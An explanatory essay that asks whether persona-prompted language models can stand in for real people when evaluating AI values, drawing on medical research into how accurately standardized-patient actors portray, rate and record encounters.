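# Can role-played personas stand in for real people when evaluating the values of AI models?

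## Stand-ins for patients and stand-ins for stakeholders

A value evaluation tests which values an AI model's behaviour expresses and whether the people concerned find that behaviour acceptable. Suppose a mother who belongs to a conservative church tells a family-advice chatbot that her son's school will begin lessons on sex and relationships next month, and asks whether she should keep him out of them. The chatbot lists what such lessons usually cover, gives reasons for and against withdrawing him, and suggests that she speak to the teacher first. The developer wants to know whether religious parents find that reply acceptable. Those parents are stakeholders, meaning people who are affected by the model's behaviour and whose view of it the evaluation is meant to measure.

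The direct method is to recruit such parents, let them talk to the chatbot and ask what they thought, but this is slow and fairly expensive. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent about $10,000 to collect 909 rated conversations from 107 crowdworkers, and they needed only adults willing to do some mathematics or write a document, not members of a particular religious community. Many developers and researchers therefore use a persona, which is a description of a person or group given to a language model with the instruction to answer or act as them. A persona could write the mother's messages to the chatbot, and it could also judge the chatbot's reply on her behalf.

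Medicine has used human stand-ins at both points since the 1960s, and medical educators have spent decades checking how well they work.

### Standardized patients

A standardized patient is a person trained to portray a particular patient the same way each time, for teaching, examinations or research. The idea came from Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces it partly to a patient who had helped with a neurology board examination. The patient told Barrows that one examinee had been hostile and rough, so he had "fixed" the man by moving his Babinski sign, an abnormal toe reflex, from one side to the other. If a patient could change his symptoms at will, a healthy person might be able to learn to produce them.

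In 1963 Barrows coached Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", a woman with multiple sclerosis whom he modelled on a real patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. McWilliams learned to simulate paralysed legs, Babinski signs on both sides, partial loss of sensation, blindness in one eye and the real patient's anxiety. She recorded what each student had done on a checklist Barrows had drawn up.

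Barrows and his colleague Stephen Abrahamson published the method in 1964 under the name "programmed patient". Many colleagues thought it undignified, and medical schools across the country complained to Barrows's dean. But by 1998 about 95 percent of US medical schools taught with standardized patients, according to SIU School of Medicine's *Model Patients, Model Medical School*, and Skoog's *Getting into Character* reported in July 2026 that nearly all still did. For some years, candidates for the national licensing examination also had to complete twelve such encounters. The organisers suspended that part in March 2020 because of the pandemic and later dropped it permanently, according to *Making the grade*.

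The actor works from a script. *The use of simulated patients in medical education* (Cleland, Abe and Rethans, 2009) includes a simple one for a hairdresser whose hands are red, itchy and cracked over the joints. The problem has been flaring up for a couple of months, and neither a moisturising cream nor one borrowed from a friend has helped. She is embarrassed because her hands look unclean. If the student asks, she says that she had mild eczema as a child and does not wear gloves at work. The actor fills in age, house and family from her own life. For examinations, the actor needs to have thought through and rehearsed every response. The paper proposes reserving the word "standardized" for this stricter kind and calling the looser kind "simulated", though American usage mostly ignores the distinction.

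Training turns the script into a repeatable performance. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017) set out standards for the profession in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*. Under these standards, trainers discuss the patient's mood, symptoms and behaviour with the actors, give them ways of handling unexpected questions, and rehearse with feedback until each actor is consistent and matches the others who play the same role. Howley, Gliva-McConvey and Thornton (2009), in *Standardized Patient Practices*, surveyed 61 programmes in the United States and Canada and found an average of 5.5 hours of training before a first role, with a range from 2 to 20. Skoog reports that preparing one case at Rosalind Franklin University takes between 6 and 30 hours.

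### Persona prompts

With a language model, a few lines of text replace the script and the rehearsal. A prompt for the mother might read: "You are a 38-year-old mother of three. You live in rural Ohio and attend an evangelical church every Sunday. Read the chatbot's reply and rate how acceptable you find it, from 1 to 5."

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a review of the prompts in 47 earlier papers, distinguishes two choices in writing a persona prompt. Role adoption is the format that puts the model in the persona's position. Here it is the phrase "You are", but the writer could instead have asked how a mother of this kind would answer. Demographic priming is the choice of descriptors that signal the group, here her age, her home in rural Ohio, and her church. If the model then plays the human side of a whole conversation with the chatbot, it is a simulated user.

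The hairdresser's script lists answers to questions that the student will probably ask. The prompt describes the mother but doesn't include her views on sex education, so the language model has to supply them from its training.

### Presenting and rating

A stand-in can have a presenting role, supplying the situation that the tested doctor or model responds to, and a rating role, judging the response on behalf of real people. Many actors do both within 15 minutes, so it is easy to treat them as one skill.

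Lewis and colleagues treat portrayal, giving feedback and filling in assessment forms as separate skills, and ask for separate training in each. Cleland and colleagues also distinguish recording what a student did, such as whether she knocked or introduced herself, from judging whether she is competent. Judging competence is much harder, because the actor must know what to expect of students at that stage. Some examiners therefore give the actor's judgement little weight. In Scottish examinations the actor scores the statement "The candidate was sympathetic and I felt able to talk to him/her" as 0, 1 or 2, and this score typically makes up about 5 percent of the mark. The discontinued American licensing examination relied on actors much more. They completed the checklists on history-taking and physical examination and scored both communication and spoken English, while trained physicians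 scored the written notes.

Playing a person convincingly does not show that someone can rate responses as that person would, because the two tasks require different abilities. Cleland and colleagues cite a review of studies in which actors visited doctors unannounced and 0 to 18 percent of the doctors detected them. This is strong evidence that actors can reproduce a patient's symptoms, history and manner, which are all that a doctor sees. It does not show whether the actors would judge the doctor as someone with the disease would. A good judge can also be a poor presenter. The churchgoing mother is as good a judge as anyone could find of a reply about her own son, but she might present her case poorly, since she would tell her story differently each time and no two chatbots would face the same test.

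With language models, simulating the user and rating the assistant can be completely separate tasks. Dou and colleagues define the simulated user and the rater as distinct components, so one model can write the messages and another can score the assistant. They also test the two components separately, comparing the messages with those of real users and the scores with those real users gave. Realistic messages from a persona of the mother would therefore not be enough to show how she would rate the assistant.

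### Four ways of being right

Script accuracy is the share of scripted features that a stand-in presents correctly. If the hairdresser's script has twenty features and the actor gets eighteen right, her script accuracy is 90 percent. A high score can hide a slip that matters a lot. In I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018), Karen Lewis, first author on the ASPE standards, describes an actor playing a widow in her fifties who had recently developed diabetes. In the script, the widow was just starting to date again. The actor added that the man was much younger and that she was having the time of her life. An intelligent student might well start taking a sexual history at that point, and this student never got to show any knowledge of diabetes.

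Authenticity is how closely a portrayal resembles what real people do, whether or not it follows the script. Dou and colleagues found that a language model given simple instructions to play a student wrote long, polite messages that spelled out all its reasoning. Such a message could be correct in every fact about the mathematics problem and still not read like a student's. Authenticity can also conflict with standardization. Lewis and colleagues describe a continuum from examinations, where every candidate must meet the same patient, to teaching sessions, where actors may respond more freely and naturally.

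Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. For high-stakes examinations, Lewis and colleagues ask programmes to verify that different actors would give a student the same score, and that one actor would give an identical performance the same score at a different time. An actor who gives the same recorded interview 7 points in May and 4 in June fails the second check. A related fault is drift, where the portrayal changes over a conversation, a day or a series of performances. For example, the hairdresser may mention her childhood eczema before anyone asks by her tenth student of the day.

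Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose the persona of the mother rates the chatbot's reply 4 out of 5 on each of a hundred runs, while real mothers who fit her description give it 2 on average. The persona's score is perfectly reliable but much too high, so it is not valid. Software can easily produce repeatable results, so a stable score from a persona is weak evidence that the score is valid.

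### Average, spread and person

The claim that a persona panel "matches" real people can mean at least three things. In this invented example, three religious parents read the chatbot's reply and rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

| Parent | "It respects my faith" | "It leaves the decision to me" | "I would recommend it to other parents" |
|---|---|---|---|
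| Ruth | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Daniel | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Amina | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Item mean | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The item mean is the average answer people give to one question. A stand-in panel that reproduces the item means in the bottom row matches people at the level of the average. Matching them at the level of the spread is harder, because the panel must also reproduce how far people differ, such as the range from 1 to 5 in the answers on faith. Matching them at the level of the person is hardest, because Ruth's persona has to give Ruth's answers. The persona must reproduce her personal deviation, which is her answer minus the item mean. Her deviation is minus 2 on the statement about faith and plus 1 on the statement about the decision.

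Two panels of personas could fail in different ways. In a flat panel, all three personas would answer 3, 4 and 2. The averages would match the real parents' exactly, but the spread would be zero. A developer who relied on this panel would conclude that everyone finds the reply middling on faith, and would miss that one parent in three finds it disrespectful. In a shuffled panel, Ruth's persona would give Daniel's answers, Daniel's would give Amina's, and Amina's would give Ruth's. Both the averages and the spread would match exactly, but all nine individual answers would be wrong.

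A single summary figure can hide all this. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. Across the nine cells of the table, the flat panel's answers correlate with the real ones at 0.58, although the panel contains no information about how parents differ from one another. That correlation arises only because some statements attract more agreement than others. The shuffled panel's answers correlate with the real ones at exactly 0, but they better indicate how many parents object.

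Which level matters depends on the decision. To choose between two drafts of the reply, a developer may need only the averages. To learn whether the reply offends a minority, the developer also needs the spread. A claim that a persona represents a particular parent has to be tested at the level of the individual, where even a perfect method would not get a perfect score because people do not always repeat their own answers. The most that any predictor could explain is the share of variation in people's answers that is stable when researchers ask them again, which is called the retest ceiling.

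Real users differ from one another, as the users in the invented table do. Dou and colleagues compared 186 pairs of people who wrote a document on the same topic with the same assistant. The two people rated the interaction differently in 78.5 percent of the pairs, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9 percent. Each person had a separate conversation, so some of the gap reflects what the assistant wrote as well as the users' tastes, but a single "typical user" would have hidden the gap whatever its cause.

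### The script and the verdict

A religious parent has already appeared in a standardized patient case. In *Medical students' personal experiences, religion, and spirituality explain their (dis)comfort*, Schmidt, Eickmeyer and colleagues (2020) had first-year medical students interview an actor playing a patient with headaches. Two minutes in, the patient got a text message, became upset, and explained that their daughter had again failed to ask her fiancé, a lapsed Catholic, to convert to Orthodox Judaism. The designers consulted an Orthodox rabbi on the patient's background and trained nineteen people for the part. One of them disliked pressuring a daughter this way and withdrew.

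The script set what the parent believed, so neither that trainee's opinion of the parent nor anyone else's affected the case. The unknown was how comfortable students felt discussing religion with a patient, and the data came from the written reflections of 231 students.

Medical trainers use an actor to learn how a student responds, but the developer evaluating a chatbot already has its reply and needs to learn the mother's verdict on it. The developer could write that verdict into the persona, by adding that she wants schools to leave this subject to parents, but the evaluation would then only return the developer's own guess. If the prompt leaves the verdict out, the language model has to produce one without a script. Medical training has a milder version of this problem whenever an actor scores how easy a student was to talk to, since no script fixes that answer either. But a trainer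 who suspects that an actor has a symptom wrong can check the script, while a developer who doubts the persona's verdict has to ask real mothers.

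## How accurately actors reproduced scripted patients in 839 examinations

For more than twenty years after Barrows's first case, trainers mostly assumed that the actors playing standardized patients followed their scripts, though they could have checked. *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence* (Tamblyn, 1989) was the first study to test this, comparing actors with their scripts in 839 filmed encounters with final-year medical students. The actors got the facts of a patient's history right more than 90% of the time. They were less reliable with physical signs and emotion, and actors with the same script differed in how much information they volunteered.

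### Scoring an actor against the script

In 1987 the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University gave the same 16-case examination. For each case, a member of the medical faculty chose a real patient and listed the features that mattered for diagnosis and treatment. The lists ran from 7 features, for a patient in severe allergic shock, to 31, for a woman with unexplained jaundice. Trainers taught the actors from these lists, and actors playing the same case trained together. Manitoba gave the examination again in 1988, with mostly new cases.

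At Manitoba, Tamblyn drew students at random and had each filmed with every case. Southern Illinois could not organise this and filmed whatever encounters it could, so its average may not represent all its actors. About 15 percent of the tapes had poor sound or picture. She excluded these and one case that only Manitoba had filmed, which left 456 encounters from 1987 and 383 from 1988.

Three graduate students in social work scored the 1987 tapes, with one rater per case. For each feature, they noted whether the actor presented it correctly and whether the actor volunteered it or waited for a question. Each rater scored ten tapes twice within a week, and the two sets of ratings agreed on 96 to 100 percent of features. This is good evidence that each rater was consistent, but not that a second rater would have agreed. When unsure, raters gave the actor the benefit of the doubt, which probably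 raised the scores a little.

Script accuracy counted only the features that the student gave the actor a chance to present. If a case has 20 features, the student asks about 15 and the actor gets 14 right, the score is 14/15, or 93 percent. In 1987 the raters excluded 31 percent of features, nearly always because the student had not asked about them or had not done the relevant examination. Students missed more than half of the features in one case, about a woman with headaches whose husband abused her. A perfect score therefore means only that the actor correctly presented every feature that came up.

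### High averages, few perfect actors

The actors' mean accuracy was 90.2 percent in 1987 and 93.4 percent in 1988. Only 13 of 89 actors made no mistakes. The total of 89 counts people twice if they took part in both years, and counts some pairs, such as a mother and son, as one actor. Four of the 13 perfect scores are based on only two or three recordings, so 13 may overstate how many actors were consistently accurate.

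Some actors did much worse than the mean. In 1987, nine of the 49 averaged below 80 percent, seven of them below 75. Six of those seven played a patient with either a sore throat or nerve damage from diabetes, so accuracy evidently depended on the case as well as the actor. Individual performances could be worse than any actor's average. One actor playing a patient with back pain averaged 82 percent over four recordings, but the scores varied so much that at least one must have been below 60 percent.

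The overall mean also mostly measures how well actors remembered the patient's history, because the faculty listed few features of other kinds.

| Kind of feature | Number listed, 1987 | Share that an actor got wrong at least once, 1987 | Mean accuracy, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 228 | 25% | 93.5% |
| Physical signs | 8 | 62% | 79.4% |
| Emotion | 14 | 57% | 89.5% |

The 1987 figures for signs and emotion come from very few features. The 1988 examination included 27 physical signs, but 22 of them belonged to two cases, one about paralysis and the other about Alzheimer's disease. The exact percentages could easily differ with other cases. But actors reproduced physical signs and emotion less accurately than history in both years, and actors at both universities had trouble with them in 1987.

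### Actors who trained together

Two actors taught the same case by the same trainer in the same room scored no closer together, on average, than two who learned it at different universities. Tamblyn compared 19 pairs who had trained together, and their average scores differed by 6.2 percentage points. The difference was 5.5 points for pairs from different universities. The largest gap was between two actors at Southern Illinois who both played the patient with diabetic nerve damage and scored 95 and 74 percent.

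The programme's experience made less difference. Southern Illinois had used standardized patients for ten years and Manitoba had no experience with them, yet their actors averaged 91.6 and 89.1 percent accuracy. In a statistical model of the 1987 scores, the case accounted for 24 percent of the variation in accuracy, the individual actor for 14 percent and the university for less than 1 percent.

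Manitoba's actors were four percentage points more accurate in 1988 than in 1987 because some of them had been replaced. Actors who worked only in 1987 averaged 85.7 percent, and those who worked only in 1988 averaged 93.8 percent. The thirteen who worked in both years did not improve with practice. They averaged 94.6 percent in 1987 and 92.5 percent in 1988, a difference small enough to be chance. Tamblyn concluded that the trainer had become better at choosing actors, though she could not say what the trainer was looking for.

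Actors who said they understood the patient's illness well scored 95 percent for accuracy, against 90 percent for those who said they understood it only fairly well. A longer list of features did not seem to lower accuracy. Actors judged their own performances poorly. Their accuracy was 89 percent when they gave themselves full marks and 94 percent when they gave themselves a middling mark. The trainer was no better at predicting who would portray emotion accurately, since the actors she trusted most scored 80 percent on emotion and the others scored 94. A programme that monitors and retrains its actors therefore can't rely on their own or their trainer's judgment of how well they are doing.

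### When 95 percent is not enough

A single slip can matter more than the score suggests, as with the diabetic widow's much younger man. In a hypothetical example, Anna and Beth both play a patient with a sore throat, whose script has 20 features, including an allergy to penicillin. Every student asks about all 20. Each actor gets 19 right, for a script accuracy of 95 percent, but Anna says she has no allergies, while Beth says her throat began to hurt on Tuesday instead of Monday.

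A student who sees Anna prescribes penicillin, which is reasonable. The examiner marks the written treatment plan against the script and takes off three points, so a plan that would have earned 8 out of 10 earns 5. If the pass mark is 6, this student fails, while an equally good student who saw Beth passes.

Something similar may have happened in 1987. Two Manitoba actors played the woman with headaches with 98 and 100 percent accuracy, and their students averaged 57 and 63 percent. The less accurate actor got only one feature wrong. She mentioned other complaints when she was supposed to be otherwise healthy, and Tamblyn suspected that this had misled students. In the allergic shock case, the two Manitoba actors were 95 and 99 percent accurate, and their students' marks differed by 8 points. Each comparison rests on 20 encounters or fewer, so these gaps could be chance, but they are large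 enough to decide whether a student near the pass mark passes.

If Anna denies the allergy to every student, Tamblyn would call this a systematic error. If she forgets it with three students out of ten, it is a random error. A systematic error shifts the marks of all Anna's students in the same direction, so it biases any comparison with Beth's students. A random error lowers the marks of only some of Anna's students, which makes everyone's marks less precise. In the 1987 study, there were 116 cases in which an actor got a particular feature wrong at least once. The actor got it wrong every time in 38 of these cases and only sometimes in the other 78.

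Tamblyn attributed systematic errors mainly to training. Consistent with this, they made up 40 percent of all errors at Manitoba, which was inexperienced, and 22 percent at Southern Illinois. All the errors in physical signs were random, meaning that the actors could produce the signs but did not do so reliably.

### Less accurate actors, higher marks

Tamblyn found that students got lower marks on two skills when the actor was more accurate. For each extra percentage point of actor accuracy, students' marks fell by about 0.1 points for interpersonal skills and 0.3 points for managing the patient's treatment. Marks for diagnosis didn't change, and the fall in the overall mark was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects are small but surprising, since accurate actors give students better information, which might be expected to raise their marks.

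One possible explanation is that inaccurate actors also marked more generously. The actors scored students on interpersonal skills and on the information they gathered, so leniency would have raised those marks. Tamblyn tested this by having actors score a common set of filmed encounters. Six actors whose accuracy was below 80 percent gave an average of 69.6, while twelve whose accuracy was at least 95 percent gave 66.1. The gap fits the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.07). Leniency also can't explain the steepest fall, which was in marks for treatment plans, because medical faculty gave those marks. Perhaps some inaccurate actors gave students helpful information by mistake. The raters would have missed this, since they checked only the listed features.

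### What actors volunteer

If actors volunteer information without being asked, the examination can't distinguish students who ask good questions from those who don't. Tamblyn therefore also measured what share of the features that came up the actors had volunteered. The average was 32 percent in 1987 and 21 percent in 1988.

Much of the variation in how much actors volunteered was appropriate. The woman whose husband abused her volunteered nothing on the list, while in the case of allergic shock, where a nurse urgently asked the student for instructions, students got 98 percent of the features without asking. But actors who shared a case should have volunteered about the same amount, and some did not. Two Manitoba actors who had trained together for a case of chest pain volunteered 39 and 21 percent. Across all pairs who had trained together, the average gap was 8 percentage points, slightly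 larger than the gap in accuracy.

None of this affected the actors' accuracy scores, because a correct answer counted whether or not the student had asked for it. Tamblyn could not really call it an error, since the training materials listed what the patient should say but not what to say unprompted, and the actors had to decide for themselves. The persona prompt for the churchgoing mother also doesn't specify which facts about herself she would mention before the chatbot asked.

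### Drift over a day, a fortnight and a year

An actor in an examination may repeat the same conversation ten times in a day. In 1988, Tamblyn found that overall accuracy barely changed over the day, going from 94 percent in an actor's first three encounters to 93 percent in both the next three and the seventh to tenth. Accuracy on the patient's history, which makes up most of the total, held steady, but accuracy on physical signs fell from 88 percent in the first three encounters to 76 percent in the next three and 73 percent after that.

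Accuracy on emotion, by contrast, was lowest in the first three encounters, at 87 percent, peaked in the fourth to sixth, and then slipped slightly. Tamblyn suggested that some actors needed time to get into the role and that tiredness set in towards the end. Accuracy on emotion also fell from 93 percent in the first week after training to 86 percent in the second, while accuracy on history and physical signs did not change noticeably. But these changes over time were a fairly minor source of error. The number of encounters an actor had already done that day explained only 2 percent of the variation in accuracy on physical signs and 3 percent on emotion.

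Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, looked for drift in actors' accuracy during an examination for foreign-trained doctors who wanted to practise in Alberta. They say Tamblyn found that accuracy in general rose and fell, but she found this pattern only for emotion. They filmed four actors in each of four cases at the main site, and two more actors in one of those cases at a second site. For each actor they chose six encounters: the first, middle and last of the morning and of the afternoon. Two physicians rated the tapes, and a third settled disagreements.

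They found no effect of time in any case. But they had only six recordings of each actor, so they could have missed a drift as small as the one Tamblyn reported. Differences between actors were much clearer. In one case, a woman is worried about her father's memory. All four actors who played her cried during a silence in all six of their encounters, as the script required. When answering questions about the father, three of them also had suitable facial expressions in at least five encounters, but the raters did not credit the fourth with a suitable expression in any.

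Six actors played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, which develops outside the womb. One of them convincingly showed a swollen abdomen in all six encounters, which the other five never did. She also volunteered information about her main complaint every time, which none of the others ever did. The raters never found her facial expressions suitable when she answered questions about her history. She could be ranked best or worst of the six, depending on which feature the examiner cares about.

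Baig and colleagues also report overall accuracy between 42 and 89 percent, well below the figures from Manitoba and Southern Illinois, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. In the memory-loss case, five of the nine checklist items asked whether the actor volunteered information. The totals count a "yes" on these items as accurate, even though the scripts told actors to hold certain answers back until the candidate asked. An actor who volunteered nothing and got the other four items right in every encounter would score only 44 percent. The results for single items are more informative than the totals, though poor camera angles sometimes made faces and bodies hard to judge.

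*Examination of standardized patient performance* (Erby, Roter and Biesecker, 2011) followed fewer actors through many more sessions each. Each of 177 genetic counselors saw one of six actors, which works out to about thirty performances per actor. Script accuracy was 91 percent in a case about pregnancy and 89 percent in a case about cancer. The actors were generally consistent over time, with some small but statistically significant changes. As in Alberta, the differences between actors were clearer. They varied in accuracy, general communication style and some aspects of the emotion they showed.

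Raters nevertheless found all six similarly realistic. This suggests that authenticity alone is an inadequate test, because convincing patients can still differ in ways that change the counselor's task, such as how talkative or reserved they are.

### Remembering what the doctor did

The actors often disagreed as raters. When Tamblyn had different actors score the same filmed encounters, their scores correlated at only 0.41.

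The same weakness appeared outside examinations, when researchers filmed 53 visits by actors to doctors who did not know they were seeing an actor. The actors presented 96 percent of the case content correctly, but their records of what the doctors had done were less accurate, with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A value of 0.71 is respectable but still allows a fair number of mistakes.

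Mistakes in the actors' records of the visits also tended to raise the doctors' scores for quality of care. The correlation between recording errors and scores was 0.38 for the overall score and 0.55 for taking the medical history. Errors in presenting the case had no detectable effect on the scores. A researcher who checked only how well the actors played their patients would have found almost no errors and still overestimated the doctors.

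## How medical programmes check their actors

Tamblyn's actors were poor judges of their own performances, and their trainer was no better, so a programme that needs consistent actors has to have someone else check them. *Actor feedback and rigorous monitoring* (Abshire, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusually thorough check. In the Simulated Communication with ICU Proxies (SCIP) trial, two reviewers looked for errors in all 116 performances over about a year.

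### One daughter, three actors

SCIP tested whether having intensive-care doctors write down a very sick man's prognosis before meeting his daughter made them more likely to tell her that he might die and to offer care focused on his comfort. The patient was fictional, and three actors shared the role of the daughter. If one actor had asked more questions than the other two, her doctors would have told her more, whether or not they had written down a prognosis. Differences like that could hide the effect of the writing or look like an effect when there was none.

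The researchers adapted the man's chart from the records of a real patient. He is 81, with failing lungs and septic shock, and by his third day in intensive care his chance of dying in hospital is 88 percent, by a standard model's estimate. In the script, his daughter is passive and never challenges the doctor. She understands little about his condition and doesn't realise that he could die. If the doctor tells her how sick he is, she shows surprise and emotion and then asks only, "What do you think is most likely to happen?"

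The actors could not know how each doctor would phrase things, so the researchers listed 20 questions and statements that doctors were likely to use and drafted replies. They added lines from transcripts of real family meetings as examples of how relatives talk. The actors then edited the replies to sound like people from Baltimore, where they worked.

The SCIP team mainly looked for actors who could use criticism. They gave each candidate feedback at a first audition. They then invited the better candidates to a second audition, with new doctors who behaved differently, to see whether the candidates had adapted. All three women they hired had also spoken up for a relative in hospital.

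Rehearsal began with a read-through of the script. Each actor was then filmed playing the scene with a doctor who was not eligible for the trial. The team watched the films with all three actors and pointed out where a doctor's words called for a scripted reply. The team repeated the filming and review three times, until they were confident that the actors could keep to the script and still show realistic emotion.

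Once the trial started, two clinical fellows, who had helped draft the script, independently watched the video and read the transcript of every performance. Each filled in a standard form, and software flagged where the forms differed. The fellows settled these differences in discussion with the lead researcher and the study coordinator.

The fellows counted any departure from the script as an error, and called it major if it could have changed one of the trial's main outcomes. One actor introduced herself with "I guess I'm the decision-maker." This was an error because the daughter she was playing would not know the term, but it was minor because the doctor would probably behave the same way. Another reply, "Umm…I don't know what all that means", was a major error because it invited the doctor to explain the prognosis more clearly, and the trial was measuring whether doctors did so unprompted.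 A simple percentage would have counted the two errors equally, as it did with Anna's and Beth's.

The actors received feedback in three ways. Whoever ran the simulation commented on it straight afterwards. The fellows then sent a written report that marked each error in the transcript and suggested what the actor should have said. The fellows and actors never spoke to each other, which preserved anonymity and reduced the risk of bias. All three actors also met the lead researcher and the coordinator for an hour after the 9th, 32nd and 77th performances. The actors compared ways of handling questions the script had not covered, and the researchers told them about changes to the script.

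### Fewer errors, for uncertain reasons

The three actors made errors at different rates (p = 0.02), although they had the same script and had rehearsed together. All three improved. The table compares each later period with the nine performances before the first group session, adjusting for which actor was playing and whether the doctor had said that the patient might die. When the doctor said this, the actor had to react and ask one question, which gave her more chances to make errors.

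| Period | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between the first and second group sessions | 61% lower | 75% lower |
| Between the second and third | 81% lower | 79% lower |
| After the third | 84% lower | 88% lower |

Abshire and colleagues think the first group session was effective, and the timing fits. But all three actors received feedback, so there is no comparison group. Practice may explain part of the fall in errors, since they also dropped by about 5 percent with each further performance, most steeply over each actor's first twelve. The researchers estimated the effects of practice and the group sessions in separate models, so their results can't separate the two effects. The baseline also covers only nine performances. Some of the later errors may have disappeared simply because the researchers had added approved replies to the script.

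Some evidence suggests that repetition alone isn't enough. The Manitoba actors who came back for a second year did not improve, though they had little room to. In SCIP, the error rate was still fairly high after three rounds of rehearsal, apparently because real participants put the actors in situations that had not come up in rehearsal.

Most programmes would not have the resources to have two doctors review every performance. Abshire and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, one group session after most actors have given at least ten performances, plus individual feedback on a random tenth of all performances.

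### Rating forms

The Swiss medical licensing examination uses filmed model performances to train its actors. Candidates go through twelve stations, nearly all with actors, and five cities hold the examination at the same time in French and German. An actor in Geneva therefore has to play a case the same way as an actor in Zurich she may never have met. Trainers first spend five days at national meetings agreeing on how to play each case, and film a model performance. The actors then train with the film in two two-hour sessions.

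In *Simulated patients' role-portrayal in the clinical skills part*, Schnabel, Bauer and colleagues (2025) analysed how well this worked in the five examinations held between 2016 and 2021. Trainers watched 1,803 performances, through one-way mirrors or on video, and rated them on a 20-item form called FAIR OSCE. (An OSCE, or objective structured clinical examination, is one with stations like these.) They scored each item −1 for "do not agree", +1 for "agree" or +2 for "completely agree".

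Schnabel and colleagues want the form to protect both authenticity and standardization, because an examination can fail on either. The form groups its items under introduction, delivery of information, portrayal and other matters, and the analysis averages them all instead of scoring authenticity and standardization separately. A consistent but wooden actor could therefore get the same score as a natural but unpredictable one. They suggest also using the authenticity items from an older Dutch instrument.

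The ratings were very high. No item got "do not agree" in more than 5 percent of observations, and the average rose every year, though the year explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings. But nearly all the raters were local trainers judging actors whom they or their colleagues had trained, and nobody has reported how closely two raters agree when using the form. Schnabel and colleagues point out that any favouritism would apply at every site. That helps with comparisons between cities, but it doesn't make the high ratings more credible. If raters gradually became more lenient, the ratings would rise just as they would if the acting improved.

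A Canadian programme with more than 200 actors found that its ratings did not reflect problems its trainers had noticed. Uzelli Yılmaz, Last and colleagues (2022), in *Quality in Standardized Patient Training and Delivery*, reviewed 138 feedback forms from six years. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainers gave the actors an average of 4.84 for knowing the case and 4.71 for emotion and manner. The written comments were more critical, and the programme learned from them what to retrain. One actor had given out information "far too easily" and was wrong about where the character lived. Another kept saying "I'm angry" in the same soft voice. A third was meant to be short of breath but didn't show it until the student started the physical examination.

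### A pass mark of 90 percent

A programme can also set a minimum score and retrain anyone who falls below it. *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* (Elias, Shields and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan to do this in an experiment on whether doctors treat cancer pain differently in black and white patients. Male actors visited doctors who did not know which patient was the actor. Each actor said he had been treated for lung cancer in another state and now had bone pain of 7 out of 10, which his tablets did not relieve. Half the actors were black and half were white. In each group, some played a patient who asked a lot of questions and others one who asked very few.

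If the black actors had sounded less distressed than the white ones, doctors might have given them weaker treatment for that reason alone, and the researchers could have mistaken this for prejudice. The actors therefore had 50 hours of training, about nine times the average that Howley and colleagues found for a first role. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about race. Each actor had to keep scoring at least 90 percent on a fidelity scale, which covered the facts of the case, tone of voice, strength of emotion and non-verbal signs of pain. Trainers listened to a recording of each of the first 15 visits within two working days, and then to every third visit.

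The researchers set this 90 percent requirement in advance, so it is not comparable to the 90 percent that Tamblyn measured. The recordings were sound only, so a trainer could hear a groan but not see a wince. Actors who met the requirement could still perform differently from each other. If every black actor scored 91 and every white actor 99, all of them would pass, but the 8-point difference could still affect what the doctors prescribed. A study like this needs to compare the two groups of actors with each other as well as with the script.

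### Students of known ability

An actor can perform perfectly and still give a student the wrong mark by misrecording what the student did. Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997), in *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, tested the actors' recording by sending in candidates whose correct scores they already knew. They trained seven hospital doctors to pose as ordinary final-year students in a twelve-case examination. On six of the cases, doctors playing "strong" students were to do 80 percent of the items on the actors' checklists, and those playing "weak" students 40 percent.

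None of the actors noticed that the students were fake. Across 40 encounters, 84 of the 659 items on the actors' checklists, or about 13 percent, did not match what the fake students had trained to do. The student could have forgotten an instruction or the actor could have filled in the checklist wrongly, so the researchers checked the videotapes. They estimated that the fake students had followed their training 97 percent of the time and that the actors had scored them with 91 percent accuracy. With the errors corrected, the strong students averaged 77.3 percent and the weak ones 44.0 percent.

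Most of the discrepancies the tapes revealed concerned communication skills. This is unsurprising, since people agree more easily on whether a student listened to the lungs than on whether she was encouraging.

This method's main advantage is that it tests the whole system against a known answer. But seven people is a small sample, and a student who does 80 percent of what she should is easy to tell from one who does 40 percent. Examinations have to separate students just above the pass mark from those just below it, which is much harder. The method also can't show whether the checklist rewards the right things, because the fake students would get the expected scores either way.

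### When the doctor does not expect an actor

In the best-known test of an actor's authenticity, the actor visits a doctor while posing as an ordinary patient. If the doctor doesn't notice, the portrayal was at least plausible.

Tamblyn's thesis collects early figures on how often doctors detected the actors, including those from Owen and Winkler, Burri, Norman, and Rethans and Boven. Two later studies found much higher rates. Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*, sent actors playing problem drinkers to doctors in training. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, sent actors playing patients with common conditions such as diabetes and depression to four clinics in California.

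| Study | What the doctors knew | Visits detected |
|---|---|---|
| Owen and Winkler, 1974 | Nothing about any actors | 0 of 50 |
| Burri, 1976 | An actor would come at some point | 1 of 7 |
| Norman, 1985 | Actors would come; some doctors had helped to write the marking criteria | 39% by those who had helped, 21% by the others |
| Rethans and Boven, 1987 | An actor would come at some point | 2 of 48 |
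| Luck and Peabody, 2002 | Actors might come during two academic years | 27 of 40 |
| Kahan and colleagues, 2004 | They had experience with actors | 45 of 104 |

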